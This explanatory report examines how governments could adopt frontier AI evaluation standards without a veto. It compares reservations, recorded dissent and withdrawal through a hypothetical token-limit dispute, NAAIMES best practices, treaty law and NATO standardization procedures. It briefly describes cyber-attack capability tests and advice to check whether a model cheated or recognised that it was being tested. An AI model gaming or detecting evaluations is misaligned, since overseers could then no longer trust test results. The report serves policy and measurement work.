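# International agreement on frontier AI evaluation standards without a veto

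## What does it mean to agree on a standard without a veto?

A frontier AI evaluation standard is a set of shared rules for testing the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several governments now run such tests. They want common methods, so that a score from one country's laboratory means the same thing in another's, but they disagree about what to test, what to publish and who should make the final decision. If every government has to accept every line, a single objector can hold up the whole text.

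Under one alternative to a veto, members first try to reach agreement. A member that loses the argument can record its objection, but it cannot block the standard or opt out of part of it. If members cannot settle a dispute, they refer it to a more senior body. NATO and the large standards organisations use parts of this arrangement. No AI body appears to use all of it, so most conclusions about its effects on AI testing rely on analogy.

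### What an evaluation rule looks like

In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) uses "frontier" to describe models with "cutting-edge capabilities", so a model stops being a frontier model when newer ones overtake it. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union. An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI model or system can do or tends to do. Results depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and settings that testers use to bring out an ability that the model may not show by default.

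In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) report a hacking test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Kimi K3 completed the attack once and reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models averaged 28.5 steps. When the two institutes tested closed US models, whose developers keep the parameters private, they switched off safeguards that the public versions have.

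Changing any of these settings can change the score. If a model has a one in ten chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is 10% with one attempt, 41% with five and 65% with ten. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed that same network attack until it had at least 30 million tokens, so a limit of 20 million would have made every model appear unable to finish it. A model with a web browser may find the answers to a test online, and NAAIMES advises testers to cut internet access unless the task needs it.

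Two institutes chose the settings for Kimi K3, but a standard needs wider backing. According to NATO's *Standardization* (2022), a standard sets out rules or guidelines that people can use again and again, and it needs both consensus and the approval of a recognised body. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus need not be unanimous, and under ISO/IEC procedures even sustained opposition does not amount to a veto.

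### One clause, three countries

Suppose countries A, B and C have promised to apply the testing standards they adopt together. A draft clause gives a model five attempts at each hacking task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. A and B support it, but C wants a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

C has a reasonable case. AISI used five attempts and 2.5 million tokens for the main comparison in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI's researchers explain that they keep the low limit so that they can compare results over time, and because without it success rates are too high for their tasks to yield a usable measurement. They also concede that the limit understates what models can do, which supports A and B. AISI estimates that the leading models can complete, 80% of the time, tasks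 that take a human expert roughly 2 hours when the limit is 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours when it is 50 million. A and B want to measure the most a model can do, while C wants results that are comparable over time, and they can't settle by experiment which aim to prefer.

What happens next depends on which power C holds.

| C's power | The clause | C's duty | A's and B's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
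| Veto | Fails, or changes until C accepts it | None under the failed clause | None under the failed clause |
| Reservation | Stands, with a changed limit for C | Test at 2.5 million tokens | Test at 50 million |
| Recorded dissent | Stands, with C's reasons on file | Test at 50 million | Test at 50 million |
| Leaving | Stands for A and B | None, once the departure takes effect | Test at 50 million |

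A veto is the power of one member to stop a decision for everyone. If C uses it, A and B lose a common rule they both wanted, though each can still test at 50 million tokens on its own. Even if C never uses its veto, A and B may expect it to and write "a sufficient number of tokens" into the draft from the start, which would leave the required number undecided.

A reservation is a member's formal statement that it accepts an agreement but excludes or changes part of it for itself. Reservations let every member accept a standard, but they can also make members' results differ. Based on AISI's figures, C could report that a leading model handles two-hour tasks while A reports that the same model handles fourteen-hour tasks, and both would be complying with what they accepted. Some agreements can tolerate such differences, but this is harder for an agreement meant to produce comparable measurements.

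Recorded dissent is a member's disagreement, with reasons, entered in the record without stopping the decision or exempting the member. C must therefore still test at 50 million tokens, but unless the standard forbids it, C may also run the tests at 2.5 million and publish both sets of results. Much of C's loss is then financial. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. At that price per token, five attempts at each of the 70 tasks in AISI's comparison would cost at most about $15,000 under the draft clause and about $750 under C's version. The difference would hardly matter to a rich government, but it might to a small institute that tests many models. Other clauses would impose more than a financial loss on an overruled member, for instance by requiring it to disclose test questions that it regards as secret.

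If C leaves, it loses its seat and vote along with all its duties under the agreement. A rule that removes the veto and the reservation still lets C dissent or leave, and makes its threat to leave more powerful. If C is home to the company whose models everyone most wants to test, that threat may influence A and B as surely as a veto would.

### Reservations in treaty law

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which contains general rules on how states make, apply and leave treaties, defines a reservation in Article 2(1)(d). It is a "unilateral statement, however phrased or named", by which a state purports to exclude or modify the legal effect of certain provisions in their application to itself. A "clarification" that cuts down a duty is therefore a reservation. A state makes a reservation when it signs, ratifies, accepts, approves or accedes to the treaty.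 A member that loses a vote on a testing clause five years after joining can therefore no longer make a reservation to it, unless the agreement asks members to accept each new standard separately.

Under Article 19, a state may make a reservation unless the treaty prohibits it, the treaty allows only specified reservations that do not include it, or it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Drafters who want no reservations would therefore be wise to prohibit them in the text. Otherwise, C can argue that a token limit is a detail, and A can reply that comparable scores are the object of the whole agreement. A might also invoke Article 20(2), under which a reservation needs every party's acceptance if few states negotiated the treaty and each consented on the condition that all would apply it in its entirety.

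A valid reservation is also reciprocal under Article 21. A could rely on the 2.5 million token figure in its dealings with C, while A and B would still owe each other the full 50 million.

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, explicitly bans reservations. Article 120 reads: "No reservations may be made to this Statute." States may still attach declarations about what a provision means. Amnesty International examined the declarations of six member states and concluded that a number of them were disguised reservations. The ban also does not stop members from leaving. The Dutch Treaty Database lists a withdrawal by Venezuela and Chad's renunciation of the Statute on 27 July 2026, which takes effect a year later. These departures should not be attributed to Article 120. Venezuela complained of disregard for sovereignty and self-determination, which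 a reservation to one clause would hardly have resolved. Under Article 44(1) of the Vienna Convention, a state normally has to withdraw from the whole treaty or not at all.

### The promise that has to come first

Most technical standards are voluntary documents, not treaties. The ISO/IEC procedures give members of ISO and IEC the right to adopt a finished text as their national standard, but members can leave that right unused. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, likewise describes the aim of its draft testing practices as "voluntary adoption" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. A government may later write a standard into law or into a contract, and the duty to follow it then comes from that law or contract. ISO made a similar distinction in *International standards and "private standards"* (2010), which says that governments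 set public policy and standards may support it.

In that setting, C doesn't need a reservation. It votes against the 50-million-token clause, loses, and keeps testing at 2.5 million, because it has no obligation to apply the standard. Forbidding reservations would make a difference only if members had promised to apply the standards they adopt. NATO handles adoption and implementation separately, with one document for the standard and another in which allies agree to implement it, "with or without reservation".

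Treaty law similarly distinguishes between adopting a text and being bound by it. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, an international conference adopts a treaty text by two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. No single state has a veto at that stage. But an outvoted state can decline to join, and under Article 34 a treaty creates no obligations for an outsider without its consent. Likewise, under Article 40, an amending agreement does not bind an existing party that does not join it, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

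Removing the veto over a text is thus easier than obtaining members' consent in advance. Members would have to agree once, in a founding document, to apply standards that they have not yet seen and may later vote against. If that document is a treaty, Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges them to perform it in good faith. If it is a political declaration, members that don't follow it risk little more than their reputation.

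### Who decides, and what if nobody does?

The rule for agreeing without a veto has three parts. Members seek consensus. A member that still disagrees records its dissent and applies the standard like everyone else. If the members deadlock, they refer the dispute up to a more senior body.

A lone objector and a deadlock are different problems. If members A and B back 50 million tokens and only C objects, C dissents and the standard goes ahead. If B instead prefers 10 million, there is no agreement for C to dissent from, and somebody higher up has to choose. Somebody also has to judge which situation the members are in. In ISO/IEC committees, the committee's leadership makes that judgment.

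The rule does not specify who sits on the senior body. Ministers might weigh the cost and diplomacy of a token limit, while a panel of scientists might weigh its statistical merits. How the senior body votes also matters, because if it can act only by unanimity and C has a seat on it, C regains the veto it gave up at the lower level.

The rule also doesn't specify the default outcome if the body that receives a dispute does not decide it. If the draft then lapses, C has good reason to prolong the discussion, because it can accept having no 50-million-token clause. If the draft instead takes effect after a fixed period, delay helps A, and C has to find allies quickly. Members could also keep the previous version in force, or require results at both limits until someone decides. Each choice would affect the bargaining in the committee long before any dispute left it.

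The Rome Statute provides for escalating disputes but sets no default outcome if escalation fails. Under Article 119(2), a dispute between member states about the treaty's interpretation or application goes to the Assembly of States Parties if three months of negotiation have not settled it. Disputes about the court's judicial functions are excluded. The Assembly may try to settle the dispute itself or recommend other means, including referral to the International Court of Justice. The paragraph contains no deadline for the Assembly and no provision for the case in which it does neither.

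## What have governments agreed about evaluating frontier AI, and where do they disagree?

NAAIMES comes closest of any international group to writing rules like the 50-million-token clause. Its members have agreed on general principles for running and reporting tests, and on fairly detailed advice for one kind of test. That advice is not binding, and NAAIMES does not appear to have published a procedure for settling members' disagreements.

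### From safety institutes to measurement science

The network grew out of a statement of intent that governments released at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Italy and Germany were potential members because they had signed the statement, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. In September the US government announced that Kenya would take the last place instead.

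The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It still had the same ten members in July 2026.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) sets four priorities for the network's members: researching the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, building common best practices for testing, finding shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and involving countries from every region. The wording commits members to very little, since they "plan to work towards" best practices and may share results from their own tests "as appropriate".

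The network took its present name in December 2025, dropping the word "safety". UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, describes the change as a new focus on the science behind evaluation. In 2024 the members had also wanted to suggest solutions to the risks of advanced AI. A narrower technical purpose may make agreement easier, but UK AISI does not give that as the reason for the change.

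### What the joint tests showed

Members had run three joint testing exercises by the time they changed the name. They ran them more to learn how to test together than to find out anything new about the models.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, a test in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore |
| Published February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Safeguards in ten languages, hacking tasks | Singapore, Japan, UK |
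| Published July 2025 | Unnamed models | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, hacking tasks | Singapore, UK |

The 2024 pilot offers the clearest comparison between institutes. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that three institutes gave the same model the same school maths problems. Singapore's first score was 89.9%, while the UK's was 94.8% and the US's was 96.4%. The institutes exchanged code and transcripts, and traced the differences to how their software extracted answers from the model's text and how many tokens they let the model use for reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

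On the reading test, by contrast, the scores differed because the institutes had put different amounts of effort into bringing out the model's ability. The US institute told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, and the model scored 82.7. With basic instructions it scored 77.5 in Singapore, where testers also gave it four worked examples, and 73.3 in the UK, where they gave it none. Nobody had made a mistake, so debugging could not close the gap. The institutes concluded that the appropriate amount of effort depends on the purpose of the test. Countries A, B and C have much the same disagreement about effort when they argue over tokens.

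In the second exercise, members agreed on their prompts for the hacking tasks before they started, which saved time afterwards, but grading was harder. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that automated graders' scores looked fairly similar across languages, but human experts who checked them found discrepancies in several languages, especially ones with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Even within a single language and with detailed grading guides, reviewers found room for different judgements.

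The third exercise covered agents, which are AI systems that use tools and carry out several steps on their own. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks that participants gave two models in each of nine languages. Depending on the language, one model passed the safety criteria in about 33% to 57% of tasks and the other in about 14% to 35%. Two other models acted as graders. Their grades differed from the human graders' in 15% to 41% of cases and were usually more lenient.

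Some of the disputes were about values. For example, participants were unsure whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. If two governments answer that differently, the same behaviour passes in one country and fails in the other, even when both use the same settings.

For the hacking tasks, institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia gave two openly released models ten attempts at each task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Doubling the limit to 5 million produced almost no more successes. C could have cited this result to support its low limit. But Seah and colleagues warned that more capable models might benefit from more tokens, and AISI's later estimates for leading models at 50 million tokens support that warning. A permanent limit based on the joint exercise would have become too low for the models that governments most want to understand. Members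 would therefore need a way to revise the limit, and each revision would give any member with a veto another chance to use it.

### Eight areas of consensus

Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published a list of eight areas of consensus in February 2026. Three concern the design of a test. Evaluators should define its objective in advance, choose settings that suit it, and consider how the model performs in different languages and cultures. Two concern the reliability of the results. Evaluators should build in quality checks, such as reading transcripts, and take steps to make the results valid, such as estimating uncertainty. The other three concern reporting. Evaluators should disclose their methods so that others can repeat the work, describe each evaluation separately, and explain the main findings in terms non-specialists can understand.

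Governments would be unlikely to object to any of these, partly because they leave the difficult choices to each evaluator. According to UK AISI, the right settings depend on whether an evaluator wants to measure a model's best performance or its performance in expected everyday use. A and B could follow this principle with a limit of 50 million tokens, and C could justify a limit of 2.5 million by citing its own objective. All three would be within the consensus, but their scores would still differ.

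### Five open questions

UK AISI listed the areas of consensus and five questions that members and industry had not settled. It did not record who held which view, so the disagreements can't be attributed to particular governments.

One open question is whether evaluators should use risk models, which are theories of how the thing being measured could lead to real-world harm. For example, an evaluator might start from a scenario in which criminals attack a hospital's network, then test an AI system for the skills they would need. This ties the test to a concrete danger. But many evaluations, including most public benchmarks, measure general abilities without a scenario, and some participants pointed out that evaluations do not always measure risk. If a standard required a risk model, governments would have to agree on which dangers matter before they could agree on a test.

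Evaluators also disagree about priorities, because no institute has enough money, staff and time to test everything. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a suggestion from France's evaluation institute, INESIA, that evaluators first identify the decision a test will inform and the results that would change it. They would then start with light testing and go deeper only if they find a reason to. This would save money, but two institutes that serve different decision-makers could reasonably test different things.

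The dispute over disclosure may be the hardest to resolve, since openness makes a test easier both to check and to misuse. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes transparency as the default, with three exceptions. It says evaluators should withhold dangerous material, such as questions about building weapons, methods for getting around a model's safeguards, and some of their test questions. The last exception is needed because developers may train later models on anything public, which would make the scores meaningless. The institute would let trusted governments see more than the public does. It doesn't specify how many questions to withhold, though it thinks only a large proportion would substantially reduce the problem.

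Participants at San Diego did not reach consensus on how flexible report templates should be. A fixed template makes reports easier to compare, but it may fit some kinds of test badly, and ISED warns that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming or limit innovation.

Participants agreed that evaluators should test complete AI systems as well as the models inside them, but they did not agree on how to do so. A system includes the filters, data and tools that a company adds to a model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that invents a refund policy, a failure that a test of general knowledge may not predict. The institute therefore recommends designing tests around each system's actual use, but acknowledges that this makes results difficult to compare across deployments.

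### How does NAAIMES decide?

The network's mission statement, its February list and its July best-practice document contain no rules on how members vote, whether one member can block a text, or where unresolved disputes go. According to NIST's fact sheet on the network's launch (2024), the United States would be the first chair, and members would discuss governance and structure at their first meeting. NAAIMES does not appear to have published the outcome. The UK is Network Coordinator for 2026, but the powers of that role are also unclear.

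When participants failed to agree on report templates, the matter went onto the list of open questions. Canada, France and Singapore later published papers on three of the five questions under their own institutes' names. This suggests that a member can make its view public, much as it could with recorded dissent, but that there is no adopted rule to dissent from. The outcome would be the same whether members can formally veto a text or merely prefer to publish what everyone accepts.

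### The best-practice document of July 2026

NAAIMES completed its first best-practice document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* advises third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they did not build. It covers automated evaluations, in which software or another AI model grades the answers, and assumes evaluators will use existing tests instead of writing their own.

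An evaluator should first establish why it is running a test and exactly what the test is meant to measure. It should check that the questions are neither too easy nor too hard to distinguish between models, and consider whether a model may have seen them during training. It then works on elicitation, adjusting prompts and settings until the model performs at the level relevant to the objective.

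The advice on elicitation is to divide the questions into three separate sets. The first, perhaps two to five questions, is for exploring how the model behaves. The second, typically 70% to 80% of the questions, is for adjusting prompts and settings. The third, typically 20% to 30%, is only for the final score. Evaluators who adjust prompts on the same questions they use for the final score may find instructions that happen to suit those questions, and so overestimate the model's abilities. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

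This precaution makes the reported results less precise. With a benchmark of 100 questions, an evaluator might explore with 4, adjust with 72 and report results on 24. If the model answers half of those 24 correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, compared with about 10 if the evaluator had reported on all 100. NAAIMES describes this split as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a very large benchmark can put a smaller share into the second set.

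During the test, evaluators should run several trials of each question and check any AI grader against human judgements on a representative sample. They should keep full logs, and record the model version, the settings, and whether the model's safeguards were on or off. They should also report the uncertainty in their results and look for signs that the model cheated or recognised the test.

NAAIMES advises evaluators to score answers the same way whenever they compare models. It allows the settings under which models produce those answers to vary, depending on what an evaluator is trying to learn. This is sensible scientific advice, but A, B and C would still have to decide which token limit to adopt.

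The document also leaves out much of what governments want to know about frontier AI. It does not cover:

- agentic evaluations, which test how well a model uses tools and completes long tasks
- red-team tests, in which people try to defeat a model's safeguards
- propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- human-uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves a person's ability to do something
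- expert assessments of specialised skills, and the newer field of open-world evaluations

It also excludes advice on writing new tests and interpreting results. The UK–US hacking test of Kimi K3 falls outside the document's scope because it was agentic. The clause that divides A, B and C is also outside the scope. But NAAIMES notes that many of its practices also apply to agentic tests.

The text is narrower than members' earlier work. Their priorities in 2024 included shared approaches to interpreting tests, and their third joint exercise was entirely about agents. The narrow scope probably made agreement easier, but there's no evidence that members chose it for that reason. NAAIMES says it chose this scope because new evaluators will probably start with automated tests and other organisations have already published guidance on agents. In Seoul, members also planned to work on further best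 practices, particularly for agents. None of the published documents shows that members attempted a broader text and failed.

### The American position

The United States has greatly influenced this work and has been open about its aims. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI called the February list a "preliminary consensus", a more cautious description than the UK's. CAISI wanted technical practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and promised to keep advocating for US interests in the network. It also has a mandate to help industry develop voluntary standards.

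Much of the American influence comes through drafting. Early in 2026 NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, for public comment. CAISI said the network's consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, including this draft. The July document builds on NIST AI 800-2 more than on any other text, and takes from it three principles for designing a test: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and costs should be controlled. A member that supplies the first draft may seldom need a veto, because the others start from its text.

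US participation in the joint tests has been less consistent. The American institute co-led the first exercise, but Seah and colleagues do not list the United States among the participants in the third. The United States had not withdrawn from the network, though. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists it as represented at the July 2025 meeting, and the third exercise used CAISI's version of one hacking benchmark.

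The US government has combined voluntary testing with direct intervention. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. Wang (2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework. Unless the US shared the framework privately, other governments could not align their tests with it.

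### The September call and the Paris Declaration

Other governments have asked for more than voluntary testing. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (21 September 2026), 22 leaders called on companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess a model's risks. They called on governments to develop and coordinate common standards, and urged UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

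The 22 leaders represent 20 countries and the European Commission, since both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at launch, and the call is not binding, specifies no thresholds and creates no agency (Hindustan Times, 2026). The leaders also did not propose how the possible institution would make decisions.

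China is not a member of NAAIMES either, but experts there have expressed similar aims. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, recommends that countries coordinate safety evaluations to produce comparable evidence. It reviews 24 countries and finds most weaker in evaluation and verification than in setting up institutions. The report doesn't represent any government's position.

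Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) in Paris on 9 November. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

The signatories committed to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards. They want it to focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and on risks from autonomy and loss of control. This goes well beyond the scope of the NAAIMES document. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format, less than a year after NAAIMES members failed to agree on how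 flexible a report template should be. Someone will have to settle how flexible the format should be and which findings count as sensitive.

The declaration recognises that NAAIMES can help to make methods and results more comparable. But most of the network's members did not sign it.

| NAAIMES member | September call, at launch | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | No |
| Canada | Yes | Yes |
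| European Union | Yes (Commission president) | No |
| France | No | Yes |
| Japan | No | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Yes | No |
| South Korea | No | No |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes |
| United States | No | No |

Canada is the only member that signed both. A missing signature does not prove that a government objects, because the government may not have been invited or may have wanted different wording. Still, the table shows a practical difficulty in turning these texts into a standard. Bahrain, Norway and Sierra Leone will be left out if NAAIMES writes it, and the United States will be left out if the Paris signatories do, although American companies develop many of the models that the standard would cover. The declaration names no body to draft the framework, sets no deadline and provides no procedure for when signatories disagree.

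## How does NATO agree on technical standards?

The signatories of the Paris Declaration still need a procedure for writing the common standards they promised. NATO set up its first standardization agency in 1951 and now has standards for subjects as different as ammunition sizes and the transfer of supplies between ships. *NATO Standardization Documents Development Process* (Cristofari and Schmaglowski, 2018) counted 1,203 standards, of which 52% were for equipment, 47% for operations and 1% for administration.

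The NATO Standardization Office's *Directive for the Production, Maintenance and Management of NATO Standardization Documents*, usually called AAP-03, sets out the procedure. The October 2022 text (Edition K, Version 2) was still in the catalogue of current NATO standards that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence issued in August 2026. Under AAP-03, a deadlocked drafting group sends its dispute to a more senior committee, which is one important feature of the rule for agreeing without a veto. But any ally can still block a standard or exempt itself from part of one.

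### From proposal to draft

A standard can begin with an order from the top, for example when heads of government agree on a military capability that the alliance needs. The committee that receives the order can't reject it, because allies have already endorsed the need. Otherwise, any interested party can submit a proposal that describes the problem, its effect on allies' ability to work together, a possible solution and how urgent it is.

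The proposal goes to a tasking authority, the senior NATO committee that orders a standard and supervises the group drafting it. The authority's staff ask each ally whether the need is real and whether that ally is willing and able to help meet it. If the replies are discouraging, the tasking authority can drop the proposal before drafting begins.

If allies confirm the need, the tasking authority approves a written task that names the working group, the custodian who will lead the drafting, and the date by which the group should finish. The task also sets the promulgation criteria, the conditions that allies' replies must meet before NATO formally publishes, or promulgates, the standard.

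Before writing a new standard, the working group must first look for a suitable one from outside NATO, then for a NATO standard it could modify, and then for a civilian standards body willing to develop one jointly. The custodian drafts a new standard only if all three searches fail, and circulates versions until the group agrees on a final one. Partner countries and NATO bodies may supply experts, but according to Cristofari and Schmaglowski, only the representatives of NATO countries can set tasks and approve results.

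### When the working group is deadlocked

Suppose that A, B and C are NATO allies, and that their working group has reached its deadline without agreeing on how many tokens a model may use in each attempt at a hacking task. The chair must send the latest draft to the tasking authority, with a report on what prevented agreement. The tasking authority discusses those reasons and may then:

- approve the latest draft, with or without changes, if it is mature enough
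- give the working group new guidance in a revised task
- withdraw the task

Under the first option, the senior committee could approve the 50 million tokens that A wants, or change the figure to 10 million and approve that, and the working group could not stop it. The chair's report also partly serves as a recorded dissent, since it tells the committee why the allies disagree. But AAP-03 does not require the chair to say which ally holds which view or to publish the report.

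C can still block the draft at the tasking authority, because allies also sit there and AAP-03 contains no voting rule that would let the others overrule C. NATO normally decides by consensus at senior levels too, which is how three allies held up planning for Turkey's defence in 2003. If C lets the draft through the tasking authority, it can still object when the draft reaches national governments. Referring a draft upward can therefore break a deadlock among experts, but it does not remove the veto.

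AAP-03 also sets no deadline for the tasking authority to choose among its three options. A draft could wait there indefinitely.

### Six possible replies

Once the tasking authority approves a final draft, the Standardization Office sends it to all allies with a draft of the agreement to implement it, called a standardization agreement (STANAG). Each ally should give one of six replies by the tasking authority's deadline.

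| Reply | What the ally intends | Counts towards the criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Ratifying and implementing | Apply the standard, on a stated schedule | Yes |
| Ratifying and implementing, with reservations | Apply it on a stated schedule, except for the parts it names | Yes |
| Ratifying, future implementation | Apply it, with no schedule yet | Yes |
| Ratifying, future implementation, with reservations | Apply it with no schedule yet, except for the parts it names | Yes |
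| Not ratifying | Stay out because it disagrees or cannot implement the standard | No |
| Not participating | Stay out because it lacks the capability, the staff or the wish to take part | No |

AAP-03 treats an ally's refusal to ratify a standard as an abstention rather than a veto, so the other allies can go ahead. However, the refusing ally must say whether it only cannot implement the standard or also objects to its promulgation. If it objects within the time allowed, ratification stops and the draft goes back to the tasking authority.

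C can therefore oppose the 50-million-token limit in three ways. It can ratify the standard with a reservation and keep testing at 2.5 million tokens. It can decline to ratify and let A and B proceed. Or it can object and stop the standard for everyone. AAP-03 does not require C to show that its objection is serious enough to justify stopping the standard.

### Criteria, silence and objections

Cristofari and Schmaglowski advise that a simple majority is probably the wrong default criterion for promulgating most NATO standards. They suggest considering which allies contribute most to the capability concerned, how urgent the standard is and how forces will use it. For NATO's standard on replenishing ships at sea, for example, it matters less whether 17 of the 32 allies ratify than whether the ones with the relevant ships do, since five allies are landlocked. An equivalent rule for an AI evaluation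 standard might require ratification by the countries that have their own testing institutes.

The tasking authority sets the criteria in the original task and can refine them when it sends the draft for ratification. Both steps happen before allies reply, which makes it harder to lower the threshold just to save an unpopular text.

If the replies meet the criteria and nobody has objected, the Standardization Office asks allies to approve promulgation through a silence procedure. If any ally objects within ten working days, the office refers the matter to the tasking authority for guidance. Otherwise, it promulgates the STANAG and the standard.

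A silence procedure saves work for governments that agree. For example, under the Estonian Defence Forces' internal guide, *NATO standardimisdokumentide menetlemise juhend Kaitseväes* (2026), staff formally process a document under silence only if Estonia wants to object to it, or to stress its importance and check its use. These documents include requests to promulgate a standard and requests to send one for ratification, so an ally may have a chance to object before ratification begins. But a government's silence can mean either that it supports a standard or that it has not read it.

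If a draft standard meets an objection during ratification, the tasking authority can only allow more time, return the draft to the working group with guidance, or abandon the work. It cannot promulgate the standard over the objection. More time helps only if the objector changes its mind, and a new draft must go through ratification again.

If the tasking authority takes no action for six months after the ratification deadline, the Standardization Office warns it. After another six months of inaction, the office withdraws the draft. An ally that prefers no standard can therefore block one by objecting and waiting about a year, provided the tasking authority can't agree on what to do.

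Any ally can veto a NATO standard, even when it is urgent. The NATO Standardization Office states that "No exceptional circumstance can be declared to rule against consensus." Under the fast-track procedure, the tasking authority sets as short a ratification period as possible, and the only condition for promulgation is that no ally objects by the end of it. NATO drops its usual requirement for a certain level of positive support. Allies must then review the standard within two years, and the tasking authority may cancel it if it still has too little support.

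The fast track would suit token limits for AI tests, because these limits can become outdated within months. Governments could publish a provisional limit quickly and find out later how many of them were willing to use it. But the procedure would work only if nobody opposed the limit strongly enough to block it.

### Even a recommendation can fail

NATO also issues standardization recommendations (STANRECs), which are voluntary and apply only to equipment. They cover practices that are useful but not necessary for forces to operate together. Allies use a STANAG when a standard is necessary for that purpose.

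A STANREC imposes no obligations, but a single objection still prevents its promulgation. The tasking authority sends the draft to allies under a silence procedure, and if any ally objects, the authority can return the draft to the working group or discontinue it. C could therefore stop A and B from recommending a limit of 50 million tokens in NATO's name, although A and B could still use that limit in their own tests.

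This is a useful warning for AI evaluators, whose international guidance is so far voluntary. A non-binding text is easier to accept, but making it non-binding doesn't take away anyone's power to block it. A government may still care about a recommendation it has no duty to follow, for example because companies might treat the recommended test as the normal one.

### Carrying out the promise

Promulgation brings a STANAG into force, but each ally must implement it only "in accordance with" what it said when it ratified. The STANAG should list the specific actions required, such as changing training courses or buying compatible equipment. Allies report their progress through an electronic system.

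According to its records, the Czech Army chose to ratify and implement a standard on protecting supplies in the field within 24 months of promulgation, but set a fixed date of 30 November 2026 for a doctrine on stability policing (military support for public order). If allies all need to switch on the same day, the tasking authority can set a common NATO effective date based on the schedules in their replies. A common date could also be valuable for AI tests, because if two institutes change their token limits six months apart, their scores won't be comparable during those months.

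In Estonia, the responsible unit analyses what a standard would require and cost, and the head of the defence forces' headquarters signs the decision. The commander then issues an order with a deadline. When the deadline arrives, the unit must report who has done what, and when. Estonian Defence Forces staff may base new documents only on NATO standards that are in force and that Estonia has decided to implement.

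AAP-03 provides for monitoring and encouragement when an ally falls behind, but no penalty. An ally that wants its troops to do well still has a practical reason to do what it promised, because NATO uses its standards to evaluate whether units can perform their missions. AI testing institutes currently have no equivalent incentive, but they would if other governments began to reject results that do not follow a common method.

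### What reservations buy, and what they cost

Because C can enter a reservation, it has much less reason to block the whole testing standard over one number. It can accept the rules on keeping logs, checking graders and reporting uncertainty while keeping its own token limit. The Standardization Office would count C's reply in favour of promulgation.

Reservations can also help allies improve a standard. An ally should explain its reservation in as much detail as possible and check periodically whether it still applies. Allies review every standard at least once every five years, and the working group must consider their reservations during the review. If several countries excluded the same token limit because their institutes could not afford it, the group would have good reason to reconsider the limit.

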